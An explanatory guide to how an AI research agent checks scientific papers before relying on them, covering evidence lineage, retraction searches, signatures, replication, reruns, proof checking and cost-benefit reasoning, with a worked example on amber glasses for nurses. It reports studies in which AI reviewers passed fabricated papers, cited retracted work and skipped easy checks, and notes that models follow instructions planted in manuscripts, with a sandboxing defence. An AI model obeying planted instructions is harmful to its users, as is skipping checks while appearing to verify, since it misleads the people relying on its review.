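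Lineage is the part of a record's provenance that shows which evidence it came from. A review could carry a signed list of its trials, each identified by its registration number and the hash of its data. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) proposes a rule for using such lists. Two claims, *u* and *v*, count as independent only if:

Roots(*u*) ≠ ∅, Roots(*v*) ≠ ∅ and Roots(*u*) ∩ Roots(*v*) = ∅

In words, each claim must have at least one known root, and the claims must have no roots in common. The two ivermectin reviews would fail because both lists include the Egyptian trial. As soon as Research Square withdrew the trial, software could also have searched the lists for every review that used it. The rule is strict, since two reviews that shared one trial out of twenty would also fail. A reader could instead compare the lists and count each trial once.

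The signature at least shows who made the claim about a report's origin. This matters because language models may accept any such claim. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a claimed source changed how much weight models gave to evidence, even when nothing confirmed the claim.

An author can easily invent a new root. Ten slightly different copies of a made-up table have ten different hashes and could pass as ten datasets. Under the rule, ten papers on one fabricated trial would then count as ten independent confirmations. To prevent this, someone other than the author has to vouch for each root. For example, a hospital could sign the data when it collects them, although a dishonest hospital could sign data on invented patients.

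Authors can also leave roots out. Bara points out that if independent evidence counts for more, people gain by hiding what their reports have in common. Under the rule, a claim with an empty list does not count as independent. This is safe, but it would also exclude nearly every paper published so far. The rule cannot detect a list that names one genuine root and omits another. False links can also do harm, because a rival who could label separate trials as rewrites of one source could make good evidence look like repetition. When Metales and colleagues labelled three differently worded reports as rewrites of one story, the share of claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted fell from 100 to 36 per cent.

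Even complete and accurate lists cannot prove independence. Two trials with no patients in common may have used the same faulty blood test. Two AI agents may have read different papers but filled the gaps from the same training data, which neither would list as a source.

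## What an AI research agent should check before relying on a paper

An AI research agent reviewing the literature has to decide which papers to rely on, often with little more than their text to go by. Experiments suggest that AI systems cannot reliably tell from a paper's text whether the work it describes took place. AI systems also often use retracted papers.

### AI reviewers and fabricated papers

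In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write papers about AI experiments that nobody had run. Three other OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) then reviewed them. The team set two pass marks for acceptance by having the same models score 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading AI conference. At the stricter mark, the models accepted roughly the same share of real papers as the conference did (32 per cent). At the more lenient mark, a real paper that passed had at least an even chance of acceptance by the human reviewers.

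Across six versions of the experiment, the AI reviewers accepted between 32 and 67 per cent of the fabricated papers at the stricter threshold and between 49 and 82 per cent at the more lenient one. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) notes that the 82 per cent figure is based on AI reviewers' scores and does not show how often a real conference would accept such papers.

At least one of the three models raised an integrity concern about 31 to 52 per cent of the papers, depending on the version. But o3, which raised most of the concerns, still gave a passing score to between 26 and 52 per cent of the papers it had flagged. Jiang and colleagues then told the models to look for fabrication while reviewing a mixture of 50 real and 50 fabricated papers. The share of papers flagged rose from 57 to 86 per cent, but the share accepted at the stricter mark also rose, from 28 to 44 per cent.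 The models correctly told fabricated papers from real ones 45 to 67 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The most accurate model caught 82 per cent of the fabricated papers but also flagged 45 per cent of the real ones.

Newer models can find many ordinary mistakes. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, such as a flipped sign, percentages that add up to more than 100, or a citation that reverses the cited paper's conclusion. They also built one of the reviewers, Skepthical, which combines several models with tools for checking calculations and references.

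| Reviewer | Errors found, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence prompt | 12% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one-sentence prompt | 37% | 44% |
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence prompt | 61% | 64% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 61% | 81% |
| Skepthical | 71% | 77% |

For most systems tested, fewer than one in ten flags on unaltered papers were clearly false. But the errors in the test were isolated ones in genuine papers, and an invented study whose text and numbers agree may contain no such errors. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), agents reviewed a manuscript with a fabricated dataset in which all the results had identical last digits. Only Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 detected the pattern.

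AI auditors are more accurate when they can check the logs and code behind a paper. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested an auditor on four kinds of flaw in AI-run research, such as training a model on the test data. The auditor was right 51 per cent of the time with the paper alone and 74 per cent with the logs and code as well, though it still flagged 30 per cent of the projects that did not have the flaw. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* reports 54 and 82 per cent for what appears to be a later version of the same study. Scientists who assessed AI reviews in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) praised several for finding discrepancies between a paper and its code.

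### Retracted papers in AI answers

A language model's memory is an unreliable way to check whether a paper has been retracted. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested three models without internet access on 161 retracted articles that had received a lot of public attention. Journals had retracted them at least nine months before the models' training data ended, but the models recognised only 12 to 18 per cent as retracted. When they did recognise a retraction, any detailed explanation they gave was usually wrong. The models rarely made false claims of retraction, with only 55 in a test on the full text of 34,070 other articles.

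Tools with internet access can miss retractions too. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, asked nine free tools five questions about each of 15 retracted papers, including whether and why the journal had retracted it. The best tool, ChatGPT 5, answered all five correctly for eight papers. Three tools designed for research (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus) did so for none. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its 93 answers about stem cells on retracted papers, Grok 3 based 53 on them, and DeepSeek based only one. These tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better. Still, an agent can look up a paper's status in seconds, so it has no reason to depend on memory.

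AI systems can repeat claims from papers that are openly fake. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes how Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher in Sweden, and colleagues invented an eye condition called bixonimania and posted two preprints about it. The acknowledgments included colleagues at the Starship Enterprise, and at least one preprint contained a statement that its contents were fictional. Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT still described the condition as real, and some scientists cited the preprints, apparently without reading them. An agent should therefore read the paper itself before citing it, even if it already has an abstract or summary.

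### Compulsory checks and untrusted text

An agent may skip a check that it could easily make. Zubeldia and colleagues gave Claude Code access to arXiv, but it never downloaded a cited paper. Skepthical, which has to read the cited papers, caught 47 per cent of the citation errors in astrophysics, while Claude Code with similar instructions caught 27 per cent. In machine learning, where the models seemed to know the literature better, reading the cited papers gave no advantage. Claude Code also wrote no scripts to test the numbers in the astrophysics papers when its prompt was a single sentence. With detailed instructions, it wrote 21 scripts, and the share of errors it found rose from 29 to 61 per cent.

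The agent's operator should therefore build the checks into the program. A serious failure should stop the agent from relying on the claim until somebody resolves the failure. If it only lowers an overall score, the agent can still accept a paper it suspects, as o3 did.

The agent must treat anything written in a paper as text to assess, never as a command to follow. The same applies to code comments, data files and the instructions that come with software. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) found that current models are still susceptible to instructions placed in a manuscript. Telling the model to ignore such instructions may not be enough, so the operator should also have the agent open files and run code in an isolated environment, with no access to passwords or private files and no ability to send messages.

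The table lists the checks from cheapest to most expensive. The costs are rough and vary with the paper.

| Check | Question | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Version | Is this the exact file the claim comes from? | Seconds |
| 2. Status | Has the publisher retracted or corrected it? | Seconds |
| 3. Signatures | Who signed which statement, and who vouches for the key? | Seconds to minutes |
| 4. Evidence | Which data or output supports this exact claim? | Minutes |
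| 5. Evidence roots | How many separate datasets are behind the supporting papers? | Minutes to an hour |
| 6. Replication | Has anyone independent tested the claim on new data? | Minutes to an hour |
| 7. Rerun | Does the code produce the reported result? | A few dollars to days of computing |

### Version, status and signatures

A preprint and the journal article that follows it can report different results, so the agent must first check which version it has. If the author or an archive has published a hash, the agent should compare it with the hash of its own file. The published hash should come from somewhere other than the page that supplied the file. If no hash has been published, the agent should still compute one and keep it with its notes, so others can later tell which file it read.

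Next, the agent searches for the paper's DOI in Crossref and the Retraction Watch Database, and looks for corrections and expressions of concern as well as retractions. It should do the same for any earlier paper on which the claim depends, and repeat the search just before it finishes its report. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score for how well an AI system handles retractions:

score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning / all papers cited as support)

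A report with 40 supporting citations, two of them to retracted papers, would score 1 − 2/40 = 0.95, even if those two papers were the only evidence for its main conclusion. The score is therefore more useful for comparing systems than for deciding whether a particular report is safe to use.

For each signature, the agent should write down what the signer attested. An author may have approved the text, a time-stamping authority may have dated it, and a run record may show that a program printed a certain number. The agent should then find out who linked the key to a person or organisation.

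### Evidence, roots and replications

The agent looks for the passage, table or data file that supports the exact sentence it wants to use. It cannot assume that another AI system's references are accurate. Rasheed and colleagues cite an evaluation in which the citation accuracy of AI research tools ranged from 40 to 80 per cent.

An agent should check that each number in a paper matches its source in meaning as well as value. One of the AI-written papers that Meng and colleagues audited reported costs, where lower is better, but stated that higher was better. The older method's 1035.1, the worst result, therefore looked like the best.

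If several papers support the claim, the agent traces each to its evidence root and counts papers with the same root as a single body of evidence. It then looks for replications, first in registries and then in the wider literature, because registries cover few findings. For each replication, it checks whether the team tested the same claim, collected new data and was independent of the original authors.

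### Rerunning what is cheap

Rerunning an analysis can cost very little. *PaperRepro* spent an average of $1.67 per social science paper with GPT-4o, mostly on executing the code. Agents also seem to do better on papers that need less computing. In *RECLAIM*, where a score of 8 counted as a successful reproduction, the best agent averaged 6.0 on papers allotted eight hours of computing and 3.3 on those allotted 96. If the original code is missing, the table describing the participants is a good place to start, because agents in *Read the Paper, Write the Code* reproduced descriptive statistics more easily than the main results.

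Some programs give slightly different results every time, so the agent needs to decide in advance how close is close enough. Meng and colleagues ran each test five times and allowed a difference of

max(1%, 3 × standard deviation / average)

If five runs average 80 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the allowance is 1.5 / 80, or about 1.9 per cent. A paper reporting 81 would pass, but one reporting 83 would not.

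An agent needs to know why a rerun failed before it can draw any conclusion from the failure. In one of Meng and colleagues' cases, a paper reported a score of 25.39 when its code scored 22.79, because the AI system that wrote the paper had taken the higher number from a different version of the program. In another, the code scored 22.34 instead of 26.26 only because a setting on the auditors' computer was different. The agent may also have caused the failure. Wu and colleagues tested ten agent setups on 93 tasks, and for 71 of those tasks, no setup could fully reproduce the results.

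### Claims that carry their own check

Some mathematical claims need almost none of these checks. In the eighteenth century, Leonhard Euler conjectured that no fifth power is the sum of fewer than five others. In 1966, Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin published a counterexample:

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

The equation 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵ disproves Euler's sum of powers conjecture. Anyone can confirm with a computer that both sides equal 61,917,364,224, so the disproof would hold even if a paper mill had published it under an invented name.

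Software can check a long proof if it is written in a language such as Lean. The software confirms that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, so a reader doesn't have to trust the authors. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The theorem is true whoever deserves credit for it. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports a dispute over that credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, while OpenAI denies having seen that work.

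The software checks the formal statement, which may differ from the agent's claim. OpenAI's September theorem includes an outside force, so it does not show what can happen without one. Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof of the case without a force in November, as Terence Tao describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026). Citing the September proof for that case would have been a mistake, even though the software had accepted every step. The agent should therefore compare the formal theorem, including its definitions and conditions, with its own sentence. It should also check that the proof does not add an axiom that assumes the result or leave a step unproved.

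The agent should run the proof checker itself if it can, because a record marked "verified" is only as reliable as the program that checked the proof. *MathLedger* (Abdullah, 2026) describes a tamper-evident ledger of proof-checking results, but its first experiments used a synthetic stand-in for the proof checker. An entry from those experiments could therefore be authentic without showing that a proof was valid.

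Even a correct proof covers only the mathematics. A team can prove that an epidemic dies out in their model, but the model may be wrong about how the disease spreads.

### How far each result should change the odds

A simple formula shows how much a piece of evidence should change the agent's confidence:

new odds = old odds × (share of sound claims with this evidence / share of fabricated claims with it)

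Suppose that nine in ten claims of a certain kind are sound and the rest fabricated, so the odds are 9 to 1. (The example leaves out honest mistakes.) The agent then learns one of these facts:

| Evidence | Sound claims with it | Fabricated claims with it | Odds multiplied by | New odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A valid signature | 80% | 80% | 1 | 9 to 1 |
| A successful replication | 70% | 5% | 14 | 126 to 1 |
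| A failed replication | 30% | 95% | 0.32 | 2.8 to 1 |

If honest authors and paper mills sign equally often, a signature doesn't change the odds that a paper came from an honest author, however strong the cryptography is. A successful replication raises the chance that the claim is sound from 90 per cent to more than 99 per cent, while a failed one lowers it only to 74 per cent.

A reported success multiplies the odds by 14 only if fabricated claims rarely pass. If people could fake successes for half of the fabricated claims, it would multiply the odds by only 70 / 50, or 1.4. The agent should also multiply by 14 only once for each independent replication.

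### How much a check is worth

The value of a check depends on what a mistake would cost. If a claim has a 5 per cent chance of being false, and relying on a false claim would cost $2,000, the expected loss is

0.05 × $2,000 = $100

A perfect check would prevent that loss, so it is worth up to $100, including computing and people's time. Real checks are worth less. Suppose that a check catches 70 per cent of false claims but also flags 10 per cent of true ones, and that each false alarm takes up $50 of somebody's time:

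- expected saving: 0.05 × 0.70 × $2,000 = $70
- expected cost of false alarms: 0.95 × 0.10 × $50 = $4.75
- value of the check: about $65

At these stakes, a $1.67 rerun is worth paying for if it catches only 2 per cent of false claims and raises few false alarms. If a mistake would cost only $2, even a perfect check is worth at most 10 cents, which might cover a retraction search but not a rerun. A perfect check is worth up to $100,000 when a mistake would cost $2 million, so the agent's user might reasonably pay for a new experiment.

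Each result also changes the value of the next check. If a claim has a 5 per cent chance of being false, the odds that it is true are 19 to 1. A successful replication that multiplies those odds by 14 raises them to 266 to 1 and reduces the expected loss from $100 to about $7.50. Further checks are then hardly worth their cost, unless the agent doubts the replication itself.

### Checking one paper

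Suppose a hospital asks an agent whether to spend $2,000 on amber glasses for night-shift nurses. The glasses block blue light, which can keep people awake. The agent finds an invented but realistic paper from 2023, in which nurses who wore the glasses on their way home slept 27 minutes longer during the day than nurses in a control group.

1. **Version.** The agent's search first turned up a preprint that reported 34 minutes. The agent switches to the journal article, which reports 27, and stores its hash. The hash of the data file matches the one in the archive's record.
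2. **Status.** The journal has not retracted the paper. It has issued a correction to a mislabelled graph, which does not affect the result.
3. **Signatures.** The first author signed the data file with a key certified by a university. This shows who deposited the file but not that the nurses wore the glasses.
4. **Evidence.** The 27 minutes come from wrist monitors that 148 nurses wore after night shifts. The agent had planned to write that the glasses "improve nurses' sleep", so it narrows the sentence to daytime sleep after night work.
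5. **Evidence roots.** Five papers support the claim. Two of them reanalyse the original trial, and another is a review that cites it. Only the fifth reports a new trial, so there are two roots.
6. **Replication.** The new trial had 60 nurses at another hospital and no authors in common with the first. It found a benefit of 11 minutes, with a 95 per cent interval from −19 to 41. This is too imprecise to confirm or refute the claim.
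7. **Rerun.** The instructions with the code tell users to install a program from the authors' website. The agent finds that the analysis does not need it and runs the code in isolation, for less than $2. The code gives 27 minutes, but it leaves out 14 nurses who seldom wore their glasses, which the paper does not mention. When the agent includes them, the benefit falls to 18 minutes, with an interval from about 0 to 37.

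Leaving out those 14 nurses made the comparison unfair, because people sleeping badly may have been more likely to stop wearing the glasses. Combining the new figure with the second trial gives a benefit of about 16 minutes, with an interval from about 0 to 32. The agent tells the hospital that the glasses may add about 15 minutes of sleep but that the benefit could be close to zero. It reports the exclusion without accusing anyone, since the authors may have planned it and forgotten to describe it.

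The paper passed every cryptographic check. The agent found the problem only by reading the code, which it could do because the authors had shared it.

### When the records are missing

The agent should compare a paper with others of the same age and field before treating a missing hash, signature or run record as a warning sign. Most honest older papers have none of these. In 1995, hardly anyone signed a paper, honest or not, so a missing signature leaves the odds that a paper from that year is honest almost unchanged. If 90 per cent of honest authors and 60 per cent of fabricators at a future conference attached a run record, a missing record would multiply those odds by 10/40, or 0.25, which is a good reason to look more closely.

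Missing information is common even in recent work. *PaperDoctor* (2026) made plans to reproduce experimental claims from 40 papers, and 47 per cent of the plans stopped before running a command, most often because the authors' files did not explain how. Of 167 plans for leading papers from ICML, a machine learning conference, 132 ran, but only 19 gave the reported number. Of 86 plans for a group of AI-written papers, only 18 ran, but 13 of those gave the reported number. Ranking the papers by how complete their files were would therefore be a mistake.

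For an older paper, the agent can look for other evidence:

- Copies in libraries and web archives can show whether the text has changed.
- Later experiments may have depended on the finding and would probably have failed if it were false. They are much better evidence than citations that merely repeat it.
- The numbers may contradict one another. If 25 people each give a whole-number rating, for example, the average can only be a multiple of 0.04, so 3.48 is possible but 3.47 is not.
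- The authors may still have the data.

If the agent still cannot check a claim, it can cite the paper, but it should tell the reader so. It should not let an important conclusion depend on that claim alone.

### When to ask a human

The agent should ask a person before anyone acts on a claim if doing so could injure somebody or would be hard to reverse. It should also ask when two checks disagree and it cannot find out why, or when the next check needs confidential data or more money than its user has approved. Some questions need a specialist, such as whether a questionnaire measures what it is meant to measure.

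An agent should not interrupt someone for every error it suspects. Thelwall used the same three models to check articles from eight journals for clear errors in their methods, and they flagged between 58 and nearly 100 per cent of the articles, depending on the model and journal. An agent that referred every suspected error to a person would therefore do so for most papers. It should first try to confirm the error with a calculation or a passage from the source, and then ask only if the error would change the agent's conclusion.

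An agent should get a second opinion before it rejects a paper because of an apparent mathematical error. When leading AI systems reported mathematical errors in the unaltered papers in Zubeldia and colleagues' study, 30 per cent of the reports in astrophysics and 67 per cent in machine learning were false.

The same caution applies to suspected fraud. Jiang and colleagues recommend treating an automated flag as a reason for further checks, not as an accusation. The agent should give the person the claim, the file's hash, the result of the failed check and any innocent explanation it has found, so that the person can decide whether to contact the authors or the journal.
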